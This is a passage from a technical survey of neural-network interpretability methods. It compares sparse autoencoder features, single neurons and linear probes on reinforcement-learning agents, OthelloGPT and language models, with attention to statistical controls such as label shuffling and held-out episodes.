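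People who name a feature by inspecting the inputs that activate it can easily overlook low sensitivity, because they don't see the inputs it misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured this problem in a language model. For each SAE feature, the researchers collected texts that activated it, had another language model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, because people judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its original examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

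Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs. Splitting and absorption would produce this pattern, although the test doesn't identify the cause. A low single-unit score in a large dictionary is therefore a reason to test small groups of units.

A unit's value to a group depends on which states it covers that the other units don't. If it adds a fraction a of the positive states and a fraction b of the negative ones, the group's balanced accuracy changes by (a − b)/2. The third feature in the example adds 30% of the positives and no negatives, which raises the score by 0.15, from 0.85 to 1.0.

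False alarms add up in the same way. If each of the three features were also active in a different 5% of the negative states, the group would have a specificity of 0.85 and a balanced accuracy of 0.925. This effect lowered the precision of the groups that Tan and colleagues formed. They also note that joining features can hide redundancy, because a feature that covers nothing new leaves the group's recall unchanged.

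With thousands of candidates, some will appear to add more positives than negatives by luck. It is sensible to limit the group size in advance, to three for example, and to choose the members on the matching episodes. The final score then comes from other episodes and is reported next to the best single unit's score.

A property may also correspond to two units being active together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that, for some pairs of units in a language model's SAE, the tokens (pieces of text) on which both are active form a clear concept that neither unit isolates. In the maze, a unit for "door in view" and one for "key in hand" could both be active only in the moments just before a reward, although each is active separately in many other states. Testing all pairs in a dictionary of 2,048 features would add about 2.1 million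 candidates, so an unguided search is especially likely to produce matches by chance.

### The best of many units

Suppose a researcher skips the split and searches the 200 scoring episodes directly for the best match to "rewarding". There are 2,048 units, each active in a random 13.5% of states and unrelated to the label. The expected balanced accuracy of each is 0.5. If q is the share of states in which a unit is active, chance makes its score vary with a standard deviation of

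½ √[q(1 − q)(1/500 + 1/9,500)],

or 0.0078 for q = 0.135. The best of 2,048 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unit will score about 0.53.

This calculation treats the 10,000 states as independent. If neighbouring steps are so similar that the recording is equivalent to only 1,000 independent states, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √10, and the best unrelated unit scores about 0.58. A tenfold reduction is plausible. For example, each episode has ten early steps in a row, and a slowly changing unit may be active in all ten or in none. The 2,000 early states would then provide only 200 independent observations.

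The number of candidates matters less than this dependence. Testing every unit with four cut-offs and three properties would raise the number of comparisons from 2,048 to 24,576. Even if all of them were independent, the best score expected by chance would rise only from 0.527 to 0.532. Luck could easily explain a score of 0.57, but 0.85 is far above the range that luck would produce.

Real units are correlated and active at different rates, so shuffling the labels gives a more reliable comparison than the formula:

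1. Give each episode the complete label sequence of another, randomly chosen episode, using each sequence once.
2. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled labels, including the choice of cut-offs and groups, and save the best score.
3. Do this 1,000 times, and count how many of the shuffled searches did at least as well as the real one.
4. Add 1 to that count and divide by 1,001. The result is a p-value that accounts for the search.

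Moving whole episodes keeps neighbouring labels together. Shuffling individual states would separate them and make the best chance score look closer to 0.53 than to 0.58, so too many matches would seem significant. Ahmed and colleagues used shuffled labels as one of their controls, and on the physical robot their naming rule found no concepts when the labels were shuffled.

The shuffled scores may not centre on 0.5. No rewards occur in the first ten steps of the constructed episodes, so a unit that is active in every later state scores 0.61 for "rewarding". It gets the same score after each shuffle because the labels keep their position within the episode. The comparison therefore shows that the match comes entirely from timing.

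For "early", however, exchanging whole episodes' labels changes nothing, because the first ten of the 50 steps are early in every episode. The researcher can instead rotate the labels within each episode by a random number of steps, moving any that pass the end back to the start. The ten early labels then stay together (apart from the wrap) but fall at a different time in each episode. If episodes differ in length, rotation also avoids fitting one episode's labels to another.

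Held-out episodes provide a more direct test. The researcher chooses the unit, its direction and its cut-off on the matching episodes, then scores it once on the final set. A unit that scored well only by luck will average about 0.5 on this set. Choosing one unit for each of three properties leaves three final tests to correct for instead of thousands. Jin and colleagues also separate selection from testing. They use their event scores to find promising features, then test those features by setting them to zero while the robot acts.

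The final score should come with a range, calculated by resampling whole episodes. The researcher can draw 200 episodes at random from the 200 in the scoring set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the balanced accuracy. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the range. It will be wide if most of the unit's correct predictions come from a handful of episodes.

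## Comparing the units with single neurons

An SAE adds a second network, several settings and thousands of candidate units to a study, whereas the agent's neurons are already available. If one neuron matches "no key" as well as the best SAE feature, the study did not need an SAE for that property. The comparison is also relevant to an old idea from neuroscience that a single cell can represent a single concept.

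### The grandmother-neuron thesis

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a comic story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told around 1969, in which a surgeon deleted concepts from a patient's memory by removing the corresponding brain cells. Gorban and colleagues recount that Konorski had seriously proposed a similar idea two years earlier and called the cells "gnostic".

The story combines three claims. The first is selectivity, which means that the neuron responds to one concept and nothing else. The second is sufficiency, which means that its activity alone is enough to tell whether the concept is present. The third, which comes from the surgery, is that the concept is lost without the neuron.

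Each claim can fail while the others hold. If two neurons both match "no key" perfectly, each is selective and sufficient, but removing one loses nothing because the other carries the same information. If a single neuron responds to both doors and keys, and no other neuron responds to either, removing it loses both concepts even though it isn't selective for either.

The best-known evidence comes from recordings of single neurons in people looking at pictures. One neuron responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, which suggested that a cell could respond to a particular person and not just to a particular image. But Gorban and colleagues note that it did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*.

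The recordings could not test the other parts of the thesis, because researchers cannot show a patient every concept and did not remove the neuron to see whether the patient forgot Aniston. Electrodes also reach only a tiny share of the brain's neurons, so researchers would have been very unlikely to find a neuron for Aniston if there were only one. Many others probably respond to her too. Gorban and colleagues call the pure grandmother cell an abstraction and describe the current view as sparse coding, in which more than one cell represents a concept.

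The neuron's response to Kudrow shows that it isn't selective for Aniston, but it might still be selective for the cast of *Friends*. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a similar example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. A researcher looking for mammals would say the unit has one meaning, while one looking for species would say it has two.

### Testing the thesis on an agent

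An agent is easier to test than a brain because researchers can record every neuron. They score each neuron on each property, then count how many neurons pass for each property and how many properties each neuron passes for. If many neurons pass for one property, that is evidence against loss on removal, and if one neuron passes for unrelated properties, that is evidence against selectivity.

The table uses the constructed maze again. The layer has 64 neurons, 59 of which match nothing, and an SAE has learned 2,048 features from it. The researcher chose each cut-off on the matching episodes and measured balanced accuracy on the final scoring episodes. The pass mark is 0.85.

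| Unit | Early | No key | Rewarding | Properties passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Neuron 5 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Neurons that pass | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| Best SAE feature for each property | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | |

None of these neurons matches every part of the thesis. Neurons 2 and 3 both track "no key", so the agent could probably do without one of them. Neuron 1 tracks only "early", which Neuron 4 also tracks. Neuron 4 is the only one that passes the test for "rewarding", but it is not selective.

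The SAE makes little difference for "no key", where Neuron 2 is just as good. It helps most with "rewarding", where the score rises only from 0.88 for Neuron 4 to 0.96 for the SAE feature, but precision rises from 21% to 62%. Both are active in 475 of the 500 rewarding states, but Neuron 4 is also active in 1,600 early states and 150 others, while the SAE feature is active in only 295 non-rewarding states.

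The counts depend on the pass mark. At 0.80, Neuron 5 would pass the test for "rewarding", but so would any neuron that is active whenever the agent holds a key, because the overlap between the two properties alone gives a score of 0.82. At 0.90, Neuron 4, the clearest case of a mixed neuron, would not pass for any property and would drop out of the count. Publishing the whole table of scores is safer than publishing the counts alone.

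A neuron's passing the test for two properties is evidence of mixing only if the properties are unrelated. "Early" and "rewarding" never hold in the same state of this maze, so Neuron 4 must be responding to two separate sets of states. A neuron that passed for both "rewarding" and "about to leave the room" might be responding to just one kind of event, a door opening.

A fair comparison also has to account for the number of candidates. In the earlier example with 1,000 independent states, the best of 2,048 unrelated units scored about 0.58 by chance, while the best of 64 would score only about 0.56. Scoring the selected units on held-out episodes removes the larger set's advantage. The researcher can estimate a range for the difference between two units by resampling whole episodes, scoring both units on each sample and subtracting one score from the other.

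In layers where activations can be negative, each neuron should count as two candidates, one for strongly positive and one for strongly negative activations, because the two can respond to different things. An SAE can give each its own feature, so a comparison that ignored the negative side would favour the SAE.

### Measuring salience and selectivity

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, replace the pass mark with two continuous measures. They start from mutual information, which is how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether a concept holds. A neuron's salience for concept j is

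sⱼ = −log(share of neurons with at least as much information about j),

and its selectivity divides this by the total over all C concepts:

selectivity = sⱼ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_C).

A neuron can be the most informative in the network about one concept and still have low selectivity, because it is also informative about many other concepts.

The measures were applied to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tabular data, using emergency department records. The concepts were diagnostic codes, and the network had 2,304 neurons across 12 layers. When the task was to predict a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, the best neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital disorders, and only four other neurons carried as much information about that code. In another task, the neuron with the most information about transport accidents had a selectivity of only 0.30.

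The highest selectivity in any of the four tasks was 0.73, and the best neuron-concept pair was statistically significant in only two tasks. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells.

Their test needs a long list of concepts. If a neuron's salience and selectivity were due to chance, a selectivity of at least s would occur with probability (1 − s)^(C−1) for C concepts. For example, if one of 64 neurons ranks first for "early" and exactly in the middle for the two other maze properties, its selectivity is log 64 / (log 64 + 2 log 2) = 0.75. With only three properties, the probability of a selectivity at least that high is 0.25² = 0.06, even before any correction for the number of pairs tested. The measure also ignores every concept not on the list, so a short list makes neurons look more selective than they are.

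### Logical conditions in LunarLander and Blackjack

A neuron that matches no single property may still match a combination of several. Jiang and colleagues searched for such combinations in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a version of their work with hand-picked intervals. They studied agents that land a spacecraft or play Blackjack, using 10,000 states from each game. They counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero, and considered only neurons active in more than 5% of states.

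For each neuron, the goal was to find the best formula of up to five basic conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". A formula's score was the intersection over union of the states where the neuron is active and the states where the formula holds. Testing every formula would take too long, so the search kept the ten best at each length and built longer ones from them.

In the landing game, one neuron matched "left leg or right leg touching the ground". The Blackjack results are easier to check because the state consists only of the player's total, the dealer's visible card, and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11.

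| Neuron | Best formula | Score | Weight on "stick" | Weight on "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 60 | Player has 20 or 21, no such ace, dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

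The weights make sense for the first three neurons. Neuron 28 raises the value of sticking (taking no more cards) more than that of hitting (taking another), which is right for a high total. Neuron 13 lowers both values but lowers the value of sticking more, so it favours hitting when the total is low.

These neurons are readable, but they don't correspond one-to-one with situations in the game. If the formulas are right, a hand of 20 with no usable ace against a dealer's ten activates Neurons 28, 17, 6 and 60 together, and the agent's choice depends on their sum.

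The score for Neuron 6 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the player has 9, 10 or 11 in 11% of states, a neuron active in every state would also score 0.89 for this formula, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5. No filter removes neurons that are nearly always active, since the 5% filter only removes those that are rarely active.

The search can also fit noise. With 33 basic conditions in Blackjack, there are 237,336 ways to join five of them with "or" alone. The formulas for Neurons 28, 13 and 17 are convincing mainly because they cover unbroken runs of card values, which random fitting would rarely produce. A formula that mixes positions, speeds and angles can't be checked this way, so its score should come from held-out episodes.

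Jiang and colleagues tested their interpretations of neurons by changing the state. When they lowered the player's total from 20 to 14, Neuron 28's activation fell from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent switched from sticking to hitting. This confirms what the neuron responds to, but it's weak evidence that the neuron caused the switch. Changing the total also changes the input to every other neuron, so the agent might have hit even without Neuron 28. Testing whether the neuron caused the switch would require silencing it without changing the cards.

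### Many channels for one job in Sokoban

The inventory is more complete for agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Their networks are convolutional, so each layer consists of channels, and each channel applies the same computation at every square of the board. A channel is therefore a group of neurons, one per square, and is the natural counterpart of a single neuron. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of one agent by hand in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

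| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

Three to six channels represent a box's path in each direction, partly because some cover about the next ten steps and others cover later ones. The agent's next action comes closest to having a single channel for each direction. For each direction, one channel represents the action at the agent's square and another spreads the signal across the board.

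Taufeeque and colleagues showed this redundancy by erasing what channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of them. It fell by only 10.5% when they did it to the 37 non-path channels. So the plan depends heavily on the path channels as a group, but the agent keeps part of its ability when many of them lose their memory.

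The earlier Sokoban study found that SAEs added little beyond these channels. The channels are easy to interpret, but they don't fit the "grandmother cell" idea of one unit per concept, because several channels serve each function and nearly a third combine directions.

### One channel for several targets in Heist

Heist is a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. In 2026, researchers built a T-shaped maze and replayed the same sequence of moves four times, changing only which of the four objects lay at the end of the path. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels were active each time, at different strengths, and the researchers found no separate channels for the four objects. The channels' activity rose and fell almost in parallel across the four runs, with average correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 in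 the two layers.

Reading a channel with a single cut-off can miss this kind of code. Suppose a channel's average activation is −12 when the blue key is the target, −8 for the green key, −4 for the red key and −1 for the gem, and that each is the target equally often. The best single cut-off for detecting the green key counts everything below −6 as "green", which also includes the blue key and gives a balanced accuracy of 0.83. A band from −10 to −6 would score 1.0. Plotting a unit's activations separately for each target, before choosing any cut-off, would reveal such a code.

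The researchers expected SAEs to separate the objects, and trained five for each of the two layers, with four times as many features as channels. The SAEs preserved the agent's performance almost completely but learned the same arrangement. By setting one feature to different strengths at a single place in the maze, the researchers could redirect the agent towards different objects. Most of these strengths were outside the normal range of activations, so these interventions are weaker evidence than the recordings.

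Strongly negative activations seem to mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects. Since the order of collection is nearly fixed, a match with the label "the green key is the target" could partly reflect how much of the maze is left. The T-shaped maze controls for this because only the object changes.

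The first layer did contain specialised channels. Five could detect the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. The later layers had no such near-grandmother units, so whether a study found any would depend on which layers it recorded. In a simpler game where the only target was a piece of cheese, other researchers had found channels devoted to the cheese. Having several targets may therefore encourage a network to share channels between them, but two games with different networks are too few to tell.

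### The 2026 dispute over neurons

If an agent's channels are sometimes as readable as SAE features, replacing neurons needs a justification. The usual one is superposition, where a layer has more features than neurons and so cannot give each feature its own neuron.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which two neurons represent three colours, with red at (1, 0), green at (−½, √3/2) and blue at (−½, −√3/2). Dark red, with red at a third of full strength and no green or blue, produces the activations (⅓, 0). Salmon, with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds, produces the same activations. The activations can distinguish the two only if no more than two of the three colours are ever present at once, which rules out salmon. Even then, the first neuron has no single meaning, because it takes part in all three colours. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles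 on interpretability, gave this account as a reason for learning a dictionary of features, and Barez and colleagues still used it in November 2026 to explain why neurons respond to unrelated things.

Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire disagree. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its most famous examples. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames this on flaws in the network's design. After he applied later design improvements without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while larger versions had several for different kinds of car.

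In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random texts with 95% accuracy. Texts about closely related subjects would be a harder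 test and would show whether a description was too broad.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines how neurons in language models affect the output. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state. If unrelated concepts shared a neuron arbitrarily, the neuron would tend to add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, promotes the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

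They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. This is evidence against the claim about loss on removal, even though the neurons involved generally have meanings related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

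The first replies examined how far the results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each piece of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from the routing of text before it reached the neurons. The test has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that interpretability should help predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which is harder than describing neurons on familiar text.

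The new results weaken the case for treating neurons as unreadable by default. They don't establish the grandmother thesis, and neither Cammarata nor Tigges and colleagues claim that every neuron has one meaning. The results also mainly concern strong activations, whereas many signs of superposition would appear in weak ones. Removing weak activations does little harm to the model's performance, which suggests that the model depends on them little. This is a better argument for reading individual neurons than the readability of their strong activations.

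### What would have to hold in an agent

This evidence comes from image and language models, and several conditions would have to hold for it to carry over to an agent. The most basic is that the agent's neurons, like those Tigges and colleagues study, come after a nonlinear step that acts on each neuron separately. This step gives individual neurons a special status. In a purely linear layer, one could mix the neurons and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the agent's behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues make this point about the layers that first process the Sokoban board. There is little reason to expect a search for meaningful neurons in such a layer to succeed.

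The agent would also have to depend mainly on strong activations. A researcher can test this by keeping only the strongest activations in each state, setting the rest to zero and measuring how much the action probabilities and value estimates change. In Heist, keeping only the strongest might discard information the agent needs, because differences in strength distinguish the targets and values near zero mark places already dealt with.

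Single neurons could be easier to interpret in a small agent because a game has far fewer concepts than a language, but they could also be harder to interpret because there are fewer of them. The Blackjack network has only 64 per layer. If small agents behave like Cammarata's small image models, their neurons will represent broad categories. A neuron for useful objects would then seem to mix several concepts if the list of properties included "key" and "door" but not "useful object".

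The John neuron suggests another check on mixed neurons, which is to look at how they affect the agent's actions. If Neuron 4 in the constructed maze makes "move forward" more likely both early in the episode and at a door, its two roles have the same effect on behaviour. A table of balanced accuracies doesn't show this, because it describes only when a neuron is active.

Finally, the agent's states would have to vary enough to reveal a neuron's second meaning, if it has one. A language model processes billions of words of text on many subjects, while an agent may see one maze with a fixed order of events. The comparison should therefore also test both the neurons and the SAE features on the recordings from altered starting positions.

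## Comparing the units with linear probes

A linear probe uses labels to learn which weighted sum of a layer's neurons best separates states with a property from states without it, so it is a stricter comparison than a single neuron. If a probe identifies "no key" states almost perfectly from a layer's activations while the best unit scores 0.7, the layer contains information that no single unit found so far captures.

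### How to train a probe

For a layer with activations x₁, x₂, x₃, …, the probe computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

and turns the sum into a probability that the property holds, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Training adjusts the weights and b to minimise the average of −log p over the positive states and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. This method is logistic regression. The support vector machine that Clay and colleagues fitted to the maze agent draws the same kind of boundary by a different criterion.

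The researcher can use the same three sets of episodes for a probe, fitting its weights on the episodes used for finding units, choosing the penalty and cut-off on the episodes used for matching, and scoring it once on the final set. When only 5% of states are rewarding, a probe trained on the unweighted average loss can keep that loss low by giving every state a low probability. A cut-off of p = 0.5 will then miss most rewarding states. The researcher can correct this by counting each rewarding state 19 times during training or by using balanced accuracy to choose the cut-off.

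A probe's score on its training episodes is very weak evidence that the neurons encode the property. A probe on 256 neurons has 257 adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any labels for 200 distinct states, including random ones. A score on held-out episodes shows that a weighted sum of the neurons can recover at least that much information about the property, though a more complex readout might recover more.

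Each neuron is a possible linear probe, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the rest. A feature of an SAE with an L1 penalty is too, because its activation passes a cut-off exactly when a weighted sum of the neurons does. The best possible probe therefore can't do worse than the best of these units. This guarantee doesn't cover a top-k feature, whose activity also depends on how strongly the other features respond, or a group that counts as active when any member is.

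### What a unit's score adds

A researcher fits a probe to a labelled property, so a high score shows that the property can be read from the layer. An unsupervised unit is defined before anyone uses the labels. If it scores well on held-out episodes, the property can be read from the layer, and one of the layer's neurons, or a unit learned from the activations alone, already tracks it.

As Olah noted, a probe can read "red" from a layer that has no unit for red. The localist toy code has one neuron for each of four situations, and there are 14 ways to sort those situations into yes and no, leaving out "always" and "never". A probe can read all 14 without error by giving a weight of 1 to each neuron whose situation counts as yes. It reads "early and near, or late and far", which is hardly a concept, as easily as "early". Single neurons match only eight of the 14, namely each situation and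 its absence. A perfect probe score is therefore weak evidence that a layer is organised around the property.

The opposite case, in which a probe reveals something that no single neuron does, needs only two neurons. Suppose that in the constructed maze, where each door uses up a key, neuron 1 counts the keys picked up so far and neuron 2 counts the doors opened so far, and that these eight combinations are equally common:

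| | Activations (neuron 1, neuron 2) |
|---|---|
| Key in hand | (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2), (4, 3) |
| No key | (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) |

Neuron 1 is slightly higher when the agent has a key, and its balanced accuracy for "key in hand" is 0.625 at every useful cut-off. Neuron 2 takes the same values in both rows, so it scores 0.5. But neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is always 1 with a key and 0 without one, so a probe with weights of 1 and −1 makes no mistakes.

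The probe would have found a boundary for many other properties, so its success doesn't show whether "key in hand" is a natural way to divide up this layer. An SAE could provide evidence on this, because it can rebuild all eight combinations from one feature for "doors opened", with direction (1, 1), and one for "key in hand", with direction (1, 0). On average, 1.25 of these features are active per state, compared with 1.625 of the original neurons. Training the SAE for sparsity would therefore favour a unit for the key without using any labels for it.

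### Reading plans from a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues used probes to test whether a Sokoban agent plans ahead. They probed for two concepts at each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. The classes for each concept are up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the episode, so the probes have to predict its future behaviour from its present activations.

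The agent has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square. A 1×1 probe receives only the 32 activations at one square, while a 3×3 probe also receives those of the eight squares around it. With five classes, the 1×1 probe has 160 weights and the 3×3 probe has 1,440, few enough to make overfitting unlikely with 3,000 training episodes. The test set came from 1,000 other episodes.

Some of what the probes predict can be read directly from the board. For example, no box will ever leave a square occupied by a wall. Bush and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw observation, and the probes trained on the agent's activations did far better. Including the neighbouring squares helped the observation probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes. This suggests that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square's position in the layer.

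They reported macro F1 because "never" is by far the most common class. If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always predicted "never" would have a macro F1 of only 0.18, the average of 0.89 for that class and zero for each of the other four.

A probe's weights can also be used to try to change the agent's behaviour, by adding them to its activations. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

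| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In most cases, random vectors also worked about 30% of the time, so the control was necessary. Their success rates varied between vectors, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Some probably just disrupted the short route.

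A good probe score doesn't guarantee that changing the activations along the probe's direction will change the agent's action. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports such interventions on an agent of the same design in much harder levels. The probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4%, and the intervention changed the agent's action accordingly in 49.3% of cases. A probe for the next box had an F1 of 74.2%, but the intervention worked in only 5.5% of cases. Weak effects are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers changed the activations at one square at a time, and the activations at other squares still conflicted with the change.

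Probes alone could not show whether the plan was spread over many of the 32 activations or concentrated in a few. The path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues later found in an agent of this design suggest that it was concentrated in a few, and that the probes were decoding information the network already keeps in separate units. The earlier Sokoban study had also found that single channels predicted the agent's actions about as well as probes did, and that SAE features did slightly worse.

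### Board positions in Othello

The gap between probes and units was much wider in a test on Othello, a board game in which players capture pieces by flipping them to their own colour. The test used OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from transcripts of randomly played games. It was trained without rewards, so it isn't a reinforcement-learning agent, and its training didn't favour good moves over bad ones. But the board provides a clear list of properties to test, because each of the 64 squares is either empty, occupied by the player to move or occupied by the opponent.

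This gives 192 properties. Huben (2024), in *Research Report: Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, trained probes for all of them on a layer of 512 neurons. The probes reached an AUC above 0.9 for 180 properties, all except the 12 about the four central squares. He then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the same layer and looked for the best single feature for each property. Only nine properties had a feature with an AUC above 0.9, and all nine were about whether a square was empty. After commenters suggested using an earlier layer and letting the encoder's weights differ from the decoder's, the number rose to 33.

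One explanation is that the SAE learned other properties of the board. If neighbouring squares often hold pieces of the same colour, the SAE may need fewer active features to reconstruct the activations when it uses one feature for a whole line of pieces instead of one per square. A commenter who trained SAEs on the original OthelloGPT reported features for combinations of nearby squares in its later layers. Another possibility is feature splitting, in which case a small group of features would match each property well. The discussion suggested testing this, but the report scored only single features.

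Huben's model was also fairly weak. It got 5% of its legal-move predictions wrong, compared with 0.01% for the original. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap, because another group trained SAEs on the original model and found very similar results.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) also compares SAEs with probes on OthelloGPT, but is more favourable to SAEs. It finds that SAEs give a clearer view of features that combine several aspects of the board, whereas probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. The two results are compatible, because an SAE can help show how a model divides up the board and still lack a feature for most of the squares on a person's list.

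### Controls for a probe

Malegaonkar and colleagues show that a high probe score can be misleading without controls. They probed agents with memory on two tasks. In one, the agent sees a cue object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. The probe had to identify the cue. In the other, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and returns to the start whenever it steps off. The probe had to predict whether a neighbouring tile that the agent had already tried was on the path.

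They replayed 200 episodes for each agent and split them by episode, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing the penalty and 15% for testing. Three controls accompanied the probes, all scored by AUC:

| Control | Invisible path | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Same probe, shuffled labels | 0.48–0.51 | about 0.50 |
| Probe on the current observation only | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Same probe on an untrained network | 0.55–0.60 | 0.94–1.00 |

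The shuffled-label control tests for leaks between the training and test sets, and there were none. The observation-only probe measures how much of the answer is visible in the agent's observations. It scored above chance on the path task because the game marks the tiles that the agent has tried.

A probe could identify the cue almost perfectly in the untrained control network, even though its weights are random and it has learned nothing about cues. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself at each step, which leaves a trace of earlier inputs even when the weights are random. Training on the labels then lets the probe decode the cue from this trace. A score of 0.95 for a trained agent on this task would therefore be no evidence that training had produced a memory of the cue.

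Some agents encoded the cue but didn't act on it. Without an exploration bonus, agents with two standard kinds of memory network (a GRU and an LSTM) had probe scores of 0.928 and 0.876 for the cue. Yet both kinds failed to learn the task in all ten training runs and chose the right object about half the time, as if guessing. On the path task, an exploration bonus raised another agent's success rate from 17% to 62%, while its probe score rose by only 0.016. The probing covered only two runs of each configuration, so small differences in these scores mean little.

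The same controls are useful for units. For each property, a researcher can find the best neuron or SAE feature in an untrained copy of the agent and compare its score with that of the trained agent's best unit. In the constructed maze, the screen might show a key icon whenever the agent is carrying a key. An observation-only probe would then predict "no key" perfectly, and a high score from the agent's layer would show only that the layer still contained the icon's information. But a low observation-only score doesn't prove that the agent remembers anything, because a linear probe on raw pixels may fail to recognise a key that appears in a different place in every image, even when the key is visible.

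### Are unsupervised units worth the trouble?

If a property already has labels, a probe is usually the better detector. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. It used language models and 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. These probes are a hybrid, since the features were learned without labels but the regression weights depend on labels.

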